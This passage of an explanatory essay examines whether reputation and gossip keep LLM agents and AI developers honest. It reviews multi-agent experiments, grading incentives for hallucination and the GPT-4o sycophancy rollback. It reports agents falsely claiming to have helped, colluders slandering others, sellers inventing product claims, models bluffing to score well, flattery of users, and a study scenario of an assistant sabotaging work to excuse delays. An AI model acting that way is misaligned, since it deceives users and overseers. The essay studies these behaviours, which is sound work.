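Zhu and colleagues tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The first four in the table are chat models. Zhu and colleagues class the other four as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before answering. The figures show how often agents helped, averaged over five runs. Helping shouldn't benefit the helper in the first three conditions, but it can in the last.

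| Model | No gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 52% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 4% | 69% |
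| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 98% |

In games with no announced end and γ at 0.99, gossip raised the average rate of helping across the eight models from about 6% to 86%.

The figures for individual models are less reliable. Gemini's rate rose from 60% to 91% when the experimenters left out some advice on how to reason about equilibria, while LLaMA's fell from 94% to 58%. In a second game, where both partners decide at once, Gemini helped only 23% of the time and LLaMA only 17%, despite the gossip.

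Zhu and colleagues think that reasoning models simply follow incentives more closely, whereas earlier research had suggested that better reasoning makes models less cooperative. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini fit this description almost perfectly, as they helped when it was in their interest and hardly ever otherwise. Kimi fits it less well. GPT-4o Mini nearly always helped once there was gossip, even when helping lost it units, so its behaviour is weak evidence about whether the threat of losing reputation works.

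A model that helps only when doing so benefits it may also tell the truth only when a lie is likely to be found out. A model that helps too readily is easier to exploit, but it may behave better when nobody can check.

The agents also relied heavily on a language they already shared. In another test, witnesses could post only a 0 or a 1. When nobody had said what the digits meant, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20%, and LLaMA's from 94% to 10%. Once all the agents knew that 1 meant approval, the rates recovered to 99% and 81%. The first speakers could not assume that their signals already had a shared meaning.

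### False reports and false confessions

Some witnesses wrote false messages without prompting. One agent running on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when he had refused. Another, running on Qwen, told everyone to shun a donor who had helped. Neither agent had anything to gain, so the messages look more like mistakes than lies, although a mistake could harm an innocent donor just as much.

The experimenters also added two colluding agents that praised each other, slandered the rest and never helped. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking the public messages against their own experience. If no pair meets twice, an agent can't use its experience with a colluder to protect itself from that colluder, but it can learn whose praise was false.

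A harder test let donors post their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's account.

| Model | Helped, only recipients report | Helped, donors report too | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
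| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models when the accused can answer back, but cooperation collapsed in three of the eight. One agent running on Qwen refused to help but claimed it had. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but reasoned that readers might not know whom to believe. Agents running on Qwen never helped each other in this test, so they all earned nothing.

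The last column overstates the models' honesty, because a donor who has helped has no reason to lie about it. Agents running on Qwen never helped, and they lied about it 64% of the time. If LLaMA's donors told the truth whenever they helped, they lied about nearly every refusal. On the same assumption, o4-mini's donors admitted only about half of their refusals, and their honesty score is high mainly because they rarely refused.

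### When agents can choose their partners

In ALIGN, agents can refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation, but they can't avoid it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents can also cut ties. RepuNet has 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini, some set up to be public-spirited and others selfish. Each agent keeps a written opinion of the others it has met or heard about, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides which ones to stay connected to. An agent can also tell a third agent about an encounter that pleased or displeased it.

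The agents played three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and an investment game in which one agent could break an agreement on how to share the proceeds. The table shows how often they cooperated by the end.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
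| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points once agents could form opinions from their own dealings. In ALIGN, partners never meet again and have little information except gossip, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that gossip matters most among strangers, as it does in the larger human groups that Knight worried about.

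About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. Ren and colleagues say that people, by contrast, prefer negative gossip, but the Dutch participants in Dores Cruz and colleagues' study passed on good and bad news about equally often. Because 85% of agents joined the scheme, honest gossip would also have been mostly positive, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the agents praised everyone regardless of behaviour. Agents that did so would give little warning of a liar.

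Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also found that the reach of gossip affected how much agents cooperated, using agents trained by trial and error instead of language models. They varied whether opinions stayed private, reached neighbours or reached everyone. However, each agent's own reputation was part of the reward it learned from, so the agents didn't have to discover why a good reputation was useful. *The Reciprocity Gradient* examines whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation through training alone.

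### Sellers that invent claims

Helping in a game is only loosely related to honest speech. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test, in which language models wrote product listings in a simulated market. The models often invented selling points, such as calling a product waterproof when it wasn't. When sellers faced competition, the fabrication rate was between 63% and 80%, even with instructions to be honest.

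The market's operator can't check the claims. It sees only complaints, some of them from buyers whom nobody misled. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the rate of complaints, τ the rate that the operator forgives, and c the basic severity. With τ at about 0.075, a seller loses nothing until complaints exceed 7.5%, which protects honest sellers from mistaken ones. With λ at about 3.6, a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation for the same excess of complaints. The reason for the difference is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint against one probably stands for more deception.

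Sellers made up far less once doing so lost them sales. They kept making things up when the experimenters held their reputation high whatever they wrote, so they seem to have been responding to the penalty. But their restraint depended on a short note, inserted after a seller's score fell, that reminded the model to consider what might have damaged its reputation and sales. Stating the reputation rule in the instructions didn't produce the same self-correction. A penalty may have little effect on a language model that doesn't connect the penalty with its own false claims.

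In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found much weaker effects. Agents running on GPT-5.1 played experts who diagnosed a customer's problem and then chose a treatment and a price, as a garage does. When customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, undertreatment and overcharging often fell slightly, but unnecessary treatment rose. Customers can tell when a problem remains unsolved, but not when a cheaper repair would have been enough.

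Reputation had little chance to work in this market. Each customer knew only its own history with an expert and couldn't warn the others, and play stopped after 16 rounds. These are the two conditions under which Zhu and colleagues predict that selfish agents won't cooperate. The values the experimenters gave the experts mattered much more. Experts told to care about fairness or overall welfare rarely cheated, while the others kept cheating throughout.

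### Complaints on a live platform

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (2026) studied how communities responded when posts from an automated "minting" protocol invaded communities devoted to other subjects. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 invaded communities that discussed the protocol, and in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed it without being invaded. The complaints in the second group resemble third parties objecting to an offence against somebody else. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents were more likely to object to a post if it contained risky instructions.

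Neither result shows that the offenders lost anything. An agent can draw many complaints and carry on as before if nobody refuses it something it needs, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* leaves the effect of such feedback on behaviour to future research. The complaints also may not be independent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study by Riegler and Gautam that found coordinated bot networks among 19,802 Moltbook posts.

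### What the agents never had to do

ALIGN removes most of the obstacles that a camp faces. The recipient always knows whether the donor helped, and every agent can read the recipient's report. The chance of detection (d in the forager example) and the chance that a potential helper has heard (q) are therefore both close to 1. Agents also can't escape a bad record by taking a new name.

The experimenters also supply the motive. They instruct each agent to be "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and tell it that a permanent public message may affect how others treat it later. The results therefore show that some models can work out how much a good reputation is worth when told that it has value, but not that a model will protect its reputation when its instructions are about something else, such as answering a customer's question.

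These experiments mostly measure whether agents share, invest or cooperate. They check whether what agents say is true only in the product listings and the donors' reports, where the agents were addressing other software in a simulation. None of the experiments tests whether gossip makes a model more truthful to a person.

Chatbots can also pass on gossip about people, a subject the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler have written about. Suppose a landlady asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant, and it wrongly replies that he cheated a previous landlord. She may turn him away without checking and never find out that the story was false. A neighbour who invented the story would risk angering the tenant and losing the trust of people whose help he might need later. The chatbot needs no one's help, so the tenant can't punish it by withholding his, even if he learns what it said.

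## Whose reputation suffers when an AI model lies

The tenant can't punish the chatbot, but he may be able to hurt a company connected with it. One company trained the model, and another may have put it on a lettings website under its own name. Either could lose customers if people heard that its assistant invents accusations. That company would then be the reputation bearer, the entity to which people attach a record of conduct and which loses when the record is bad. Unlike the forager's words, a chatbot's may damage the reputation of someone other than the speaker, or nobody's reputation at all.

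Whether a model can intend to deceive matters little at this stage, because any false statement can bring a penalty if someone notices it and blames someone for it.

### Whether anyone notices

Only the landlady received the chatbot's answer, whereas everyone around a campfire hears an announcement. Another user who asks about the same tenant may also get a different answer. Marsili (2025) points out in *How online misinformation works* that lying in public posts can be risky because large audiences scrutinise them and anyone can find them later. Other people can't search for the chatbot's answer, even if the landlady saves it.

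Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers are false, and a user who asks it 50 questions a month checks one answer in ten. She will catch a false answer about once every ten months. Over six months, she has a 45% chance of catching at least one. If the next version gives half as many false answers, that chance falls to 26%, so she is unlikely to learn from her own use which version is more truthful.

A professional tester can learn much more by checking 5,000 answers from each version, and should find about 100 false ones from the first and 50 from the second. Nobody could question a forager 5,000 times, so in this respect a model is easier to hold to account than a person. But testers can use only questions with known answers, and a test is unlikely to include one about this tenant.

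People who come across a fault in an AI tool may not trust it any less. In *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking people's trust in AI tools, participants encountered degraded output on 25 occasions, and their trust didn't change on 16 of them. A standing warning had almost no observable effect by itself. The numbers are small and don't distinguish people who missed the fault from people who saw it and didn't mind.

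In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants decide whether to accept a simulated AI's output in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As participants saw how accurate it was, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory requires. For example, someone who has seen eight good answers out of ten and judges the system 80% reliable should lower that figure to about 73% after one more error. If they moved it only half as far, they would lower it to about 76%.

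A minor error may damage trust in an AI more than a harmful one. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore lose more trust than one that invents a plausible story about a tenant, although the story does more damage and is harder to check.

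### Who gets the blame

If the landlady does discover the mistake, she can hold it against any of several things.

| Possible reputation bearer | What a bad name could take away | Why the loss may be small |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The user's trust in the rest of it | She can start another one |
| The model version | Users who prefer another version | A new version soon replaces it |
| The product line | Subscribers | They may not know of a more truthful rival |
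| The developer | Customers, investors and staff | Another company's name may be on the screen |
| The company that deployed the model | Its own customers | It can blame the developer |
| AI in general | People's willingness to use any such system | All developers share the loss |

A single conversation is a poor thing to attach a reputation to, because it ends too soon for a bad reputation to do it much harm. A model version is only a little better, and few users have enough experience to judge each version separately. Biswas and colleagues found that people don't even judge an assistant separately on different tasks. If a participant's trust at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her trust at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A bad travel plan can therefore make people doubt the same assistant's grammar. Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether trust also carries over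 from one version to the next, but users who see the same name on the screen have good reason to carry it over.

A professional who relies on AI may take the blame instead. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who had AI support. When he failed, they trusted him less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI didn't change detectably. A small change could have gone undetected in a sample of that size. The result still suggests that a lawyer or letting agent who passes on a chatbot's false answer may shield the developer from some of the blame.

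Earlier research on who people blame for harm points in the same direction. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, they blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human to blame, such as the AI's creator. The developer would then be blamed, but perhaps less severely. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which harm caused by an algorithm damaged a brand less than harm caused by a person.

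Developers have separate reputations. In a 2026 ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America by reputation, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (The Washington Times, 2026). But these scores reflect much besides honesty. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026), a change that has more to do with politics than with the accuracy of its models.

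Users also switch between AI tools. EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of Americans who had recently used generative AI. Between February and July 2026, the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points to 33.7%, while the share who preferred Google's Gemini rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%. Developers can therefore lose customers, although price or new features could explain this shift just as well as false answers.

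### A good name as a bond

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why a company might keep its promises even when no court would enforce them. Customers pay a trusted brand more than its product costs to make. The company has also spent money on advertising and logos that it can't recover if it closes. The brand works like a bond, because a company that cheats makes a quick profit but loses its customers and the extra income they bring.

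The bond is only as large as the future income at stake. Suppose a developer gains 10 units by releasing a model that gives confident answers when it should admit ignorance. The developer's name brings in an extra 1 unit a month until users find out, and nothing extra after that. Let the monthly discount factor δ be 0.98. The table shows the present value of what the developer loses, depending on which name users stop trusting.

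| Name that loses trust | Months it has left | Loss if users find out at once | Loss if they find out after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Product line | 60 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| Developer | no known end | 49.0 | 45.2 |

Even if users discover false answers immediately, the developer profits from them if users blame only the version, but not if they blame the product line or the developer. Because developers often replace versions within months, the reputation at stake has to be attached to a name that lasts longer.

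The calculation favors the theory because it assumes that all users discover the lie at the same time, leave for good, and had been paying extra for truthful answers. If only the landlady finds out, the developer loses one subscription. Users may also keep paying for an assistant they no longer believe because their colleagues use it or because its rivals are no better.

### When the name stays but the model changes

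The problem with a lasting name is that its record may belong to a model no longer in use. In 1999 the economist Steven Tadelis studied a similar problem in a market where companies buy and sell names and customers can't see the sales. He showed that good companies can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would trust every name with a good record, and a bad company would gain by buying one too.

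A developer that puts a new model behind an old product name leaves users in much the same position as a sale would. They trust the name because of what earlier models did. If the new model is cheaper to run and less accurate, users will take some time to notice, as the earlier example of the user who checks one answer in ten suggests. The record is still some evidence of how the developer trains and tests its models, but it is weaker evidence about the particular model that answered the landlady.

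On the other hand, when successive models share a name, the developer has a reason to keep an old model honest until it is retired, because any damage to the name carries over to its successor. If each version had a separate reputation that ended with its retirement, the developer would lose nothing by neglecting a version in its last month, just as Sobel's enemy has nothing to lose on a day known to be the last.

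### Starting again under a new name

A company can also try to escape a bad reputation. Marsili describes a network of more than 400 fake news websites run by one man. When readers learn that one site is fraudulent, the others can keep operating.

In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. People can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names, so they have to treat all newcomers with suspicion until the newcomers have earned some trust. This deters cheats from changing names, but it also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick suggested issuing each person a single free identifier that they can't replace.

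In *Reputation in the MarketPlace*, Jullien and Park (2009) modeled how new names affect honesty. Each period, a seller gets an item, sees whether it is good or bad, and announces its quality. The announcement is cheap talk. The item sells for what buyers expect it to be worth, and the buyer then discovers and publishes its true quality. Some sellers get good items more often than others, but buyers don't know in advance which sellers do.

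There is exactly one equilibrium in which the more reliable sellers always tell the truth. Honesty does them little harm because they seldom have a bad item to admit to. The less reliable sellers imitate them but sometimes pass off a bad item as good, and a single exposed lie destroys their reputation.

For example, suppose 80% of a reliable seller's items are good, compared with 60% of a less reliable seller's, and buyers think a particular seller is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that reliable sellers never lie, while less reliable sellers claim that 60% of their bad items are good. An item announced as good then has about an 85% chance of being good. Admitting that an item is bad improves the seller's reputation, raising the probability that he is reliable from 50% to about 56%, because less reliable sellers usually lie about bad items.

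By the same reasoning, an assistant could gain trust by saying "I don't know". This would favour developers of more capable models, whose assistants have to say it less often.

In Jullien and Park's model, sellers have an incentive to be honest only because buyers are unsure how reliable they are. If everyone knew how reliable a seller was, his average price would always equal the known average quality of his items. A lie could then raise today's price without lowering later ones, so buyers would ignore his announcements. An AI developer whose reputation is settled, good or bad, may likewise have little to gain from one more honest answer.

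When sellers can restart under a new name, the less reliable ones lie more often, whatever their current reputation, because the worst that can happen to them is to be treated as newcomers. A large AI developer can't easily restart this way, since journalists and business customers would know who was behind the new name, but a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model can do it in an afternoon. Requiring such apps to name their model's developer would bring them closer to Friedman and Resnick's remedy.

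However, Jullien and Park assume that every buyer learns the truth and reports it honestly. A user who never checks an answer can't rate its accuracy, and one who rates it for being pleasant doesn't tell other people whether it is true.

### When one system's failure counts against all of them

The landlady may conclude that chatbots in general are unreliable. That would hurt developers that had nothing to do with the false answer, and the developer responsible would bear only part of the loss.

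The economist Jean Tirole published a theory of collective reputations in 1996. When outsiders know little about a member's own record, they judge that member partly by what the group has done, so the member gains less by behaving well. New members may inherit a reputation so bad that honesty isn't worth the effort, and the group's reputation can then stay bad after the people who ruined it have left. An AI company that enters a distrusted industry is in the same position, as is an improved model that people no longer bother to try.

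Suppose five developers of equal size serve the public. One of them gains 10 units from a model that makes false claims, and the resulting distrust loses the industry 40. If people can't tell the developers apart, each loses 8, so the one responsible still comes out ahead. If a share s of the loss falls on it alone and all five split the rest equally, it loses

40 × [s + (1 − s)/5].

This exceeds 10 when s is above about 6%. With 20 developers, s has to be above 21%. People therefore don't need to place blame very accurately to deter a developer, but innocent developers still suffer. With five developers and s at 6%, each of the four innocent ones loses about 7.5 units.

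Several experiments suggest that people generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government decisions on benefits. In a typical study, people read that an algorithm or a person working for one American state had miscalculated benefits. They then rated how likely a second algorithm or person, working for a different state, was to make errors. Participants expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, which Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference.

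| Version of the experiment | Expected errors by the second algorithm | Expected errors in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison | 5.44 | 4.77 (second person) |
| Participants also read that the algorithms had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 (second person) |
| A person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help | 4.30 | 4.60 (second person) |
| Comparison with brands | 5.14 | 4.21 (second brand) |

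The differences in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as much the same, so they expect them to share faults. A general dislike of algorithms wouldn't explain why reading a sentence about how algorithms differ removed the effect. People who knew more about AI generalised just as much as those who knew less.

The last row matters most for developers. When the story was about a brand, people expected fewer errors from a different brand than they expected from a different algorithm. If the same holds for chatbots, more of the reputational damage may fall on the company responsible when a headline names it than when the headline blames "AI".

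These studies can't show how much a failure changes people's expectations, because all participants read about a failure. Some of the gap may reflect what they already thought of algorithms, although in several studies Longoni and colleagues told everyone how often such calculations were wrong. The algorithms also made calculations for a government, and nobody conversed with them.

Manoli and colleagues studied chatbots more directly. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants who read this version thought worse of that assistant and of similar assistants in general, whether it was a chatbot or a person. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs or all humans. The AI's sabotage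 lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's didn't lower their opinion of humans in general. Participants also judged the named AI less harshly than the named human. In Tirole's theory, deterrence is weaker when, as here, the individual's reputation suffers less and its group's suffers more.

Sabotage is more serious than most false answers, but milder failures also seem to damage the reputation of other AI systems. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. It attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people think all AI systems are alike. An honest developer would need to show that it corrects mistakes to address the first belief, and how its own model differs from the rest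 to address the second.

Opinion surveys suggest that the AI industry and the companies in it each have a reputation. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that AI has become one of the least trusted industries the company tracks in the United States, though trust is stable or rising in most other countries. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* (2026) reports that seven of ten leading AI brands lost trust over the year and that only Gemini gained, by 6 points. However, HomePage News' *Amazon Leads Retail in Trust but Gen Z Remains Skeptical of Brands* (2026) reports a gain of 1.6 points for Anthropic in Morning Consult's figures. Trust did not move in the same direction for every brand, so some blame and credit reach particular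 companies. None of these surveys shows how much of that blame and credit depends on whether the companies' models tell the truth.

### Whether anyone can sanction the model itself

All these penalties fall on companies or on an industry. Some philosophers think the model's own immunity to penalties affects whether its sentences count as assertions, meaning claims put forward as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it interacts with can sanction it. The second condition follows from their view that assertion is a social practice whose rules people uphold by holding each other to them.

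They argue that a language model trained only to continue text fails the first condition. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first but still fails the second. On this view, the chatbot did not assert that the tenant was a cheat.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a sanction. The landlady can stop believing the chatbot, as the camp can stop believing the forager. But the forager wanted to be believed, and it is hard to say what the chatbot loses when the landlady closes the chat. She can also mark the answer as bad, and the developer may use her rating to train a later model, but that looks more like repairing a faulty product than penalising a speaker. The agents in ALIGN are a harder case because they lost points when others shunned them, though the points mattered only because of their instructions.

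People often assert things when nobody can punish them, as when a passenger shouts false directions from a departing train. One might raise this as an objection to Butlin and Viebahn, but they can reply that the passenger is still the kind of speaker whom others can sanction, even if nobody punishes him this time.

Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote lecture that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack. He also set out the reverse argument, that if models do assert, they must be persons. The choice between the two arguments depends on which premise seems more secure. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious considerations both for and against the idea that chatbots can assert. Marsili argues that concern for reputation plays no direct part in whether a model's outputs are reliable, though it presumably affects how companies design the models.

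A natural reply is that the developer speaks through the model. Butlin and Viebahn themselves note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which are assertions made on someone else's behalf. A company clearly asserts what its press officer reads out, and customers can sanction the company if the statement is false. The same is true when a company asks a model to draft an announcement, approves the text and publishes it.

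The chatbot's answer to the landlady is different. Nobody at the developer wrote or read it, or had heard of the tenant, and the company would probably have blocked it if it could. If a developer speaks through a model only when it intends the particular sentence, this developer didn't say that the tenant was a cheat, and the same is true of nearly everything else its chatbot says.

The reply is stronger if the developer only needs to have invited people to rely on the answers. A shop is responsible for what a salesperson tells customers about the goods, even if she makes it up, because the shop put her there to answer questions. But on this view, the developer has asserted something different, in effect that the assistant's answers are reliable enough for the purposes the developer advertises. One false sentence doesn't disprove that claim, since even a very reliable assistant will sometimes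 be wrong. Disproving it would require knowing how often the assistant invents accusations and what the developer did to prevent this.

The general claim can also be very weak, such as a developer's notice under every answer saying that the assistant makes mistakes. Marsili observes that when people hedge, they persuade less but also risk less of their reputation. A fixed notice can reduce the developer's risk without making the answer less persuasive, because the answer still sounds certain and the developer can point to the notice afterwards. Users who have seen the same notice many times may hardly consider it when they decide what to believe.

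It may make more sense to treat the lettings website as the speaker than the developer. If the website advertised the chatbot as a way to vet tenants, it invited the landlady to rely on this kind of answer, whereas the developer may have offered only a general assistant. The tenant could reasonably blame both companies, one for using the model to judge people and the other for how readily the model produces made-up claims. But no employee of either company chose to call him a cheat, so a penalty can't deter anyone from saying it. It can only affect the choices that people at these companies do make, such as how to train and test the model and where to use it.

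## Whether a developer's loss changes what the model says

A developer that loses customers because its chatbot slandered a tenant has a reason to make the chatbot more careful. But losing customers does nothing to the model itself. It can change the model's answers only if several things happen in turn:

1. A complaint or a test result shows the developer that the model makes false statements.
2. People at the company decide that this matters more than what a remedy would cost them.
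3. They retrain the model, change its instructions or keep it from the public.
4. The model then makes fewer false statements in ordinary use, and not only in tests.

The forager's case is simpler because she both chooses the words and loses the meat. But she has to foresee the penalty and care about it, which a model doesn't have to do. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If false answers score badly, the model gives fewer of them, much as natural selection could keep a sparrow's bib an honest signal without the sparrow understanding why.

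In training, a developer can penalise a model at once and as heavily as it likes, so the model need not be protected, as liars usually are, by a loss that comes late or never. But training penalises only what the scores measure, so a developer that has suffered badly from false answers can still train its next model on scores that reward them.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scores reward hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In one test, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

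Some of these errors come from the early stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

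Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 75% sure then expects to gain 0.75 points from being right and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from being wrong, so it does equally well by answering or abstaining.

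For example, suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 60 questions, but only a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it should get 69 right and 31 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it should get 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains when unsure |
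|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | 30 |

The first row shows the usual way of grading, under which a model that bluffs scores higher than a more careful model with the same knowledge. Developers compete for high places on public leaderboards, so wanting a reputation for ability can push them towards models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues compare these models to students in an exam. They suggest that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where inventing birthdays soon leads to embarrassment. The penalty for errors serves the same purpose as that embarrassment. Ideally it would reflect how much harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why. A model could therefore lose no more points for inventing an accusation against a tenant than for getting a birthday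 wrong.

The calculation concerns confident errors rather than lies. A model that guesses a birthday may not know the right date, and the penalty is the same for honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for changing the tests, but no experiment showing that models trained for the new tests make up less in ordinary conversation.

The penalty works only if the grader recognises errors. Suppose the grader notices a share d of wrong answers and gives the rest full marks. Answering then pays when

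(1 − p) × d < 1 − t,

or, in words, when the chance of being caught in an error is below 1 − t. With t at 0.75 and a penalty of 3, this changes the model's best policy a great deal.

| Share of wrong answers that the grader notices | Answering pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 25% | 0% |

A grader who misses three-quarters of the errors therefore trains the model to bluff whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues note that several tests use language models as graders, which sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. People rating answers on unfamiliar subjects presumably do the same.

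### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Raters can also reward a false statement because they like it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the new version praised almost any idea a user proposed and supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores answers on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the influence of the main score that had been limiting flattery.

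This can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose honest criticism of a user's business plan scores 1 for correctness and pleases 40% of users, while empty praise scores 0 and pleases 90%. If approval counts as much as correctness, criticism totals 1.4 and praise 0.9. If approval counts three times as much, praise totals 2.7 and criticism 2.2, so training makes praise more common.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the launch process had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

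Public complaints probably contributed to this decision. VentureBeat reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints, and the blogger Willison mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. But OpenAI was also monitoring its own data that weekend, including feedback from users, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The testers' doubts hadn't been enough on their own, since OpenAI knew about them before the launch. The company also doesn't seem to have waited for customers to leave, because it acted within three days.

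OpenAI first brought back an older model, so no model learned from the complaints. The longer-term changes matter more here. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery. It later said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, and that hallucination and deception could now block a launch. It had previously used tests for these mostly to track progress.

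Complaints can also become test questions for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, includes a test for hallucinations in cases users had flagged, as well as tests of whether the model deceives users. A user who reports an invented accusation may therefore affect a model she never uses.

### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

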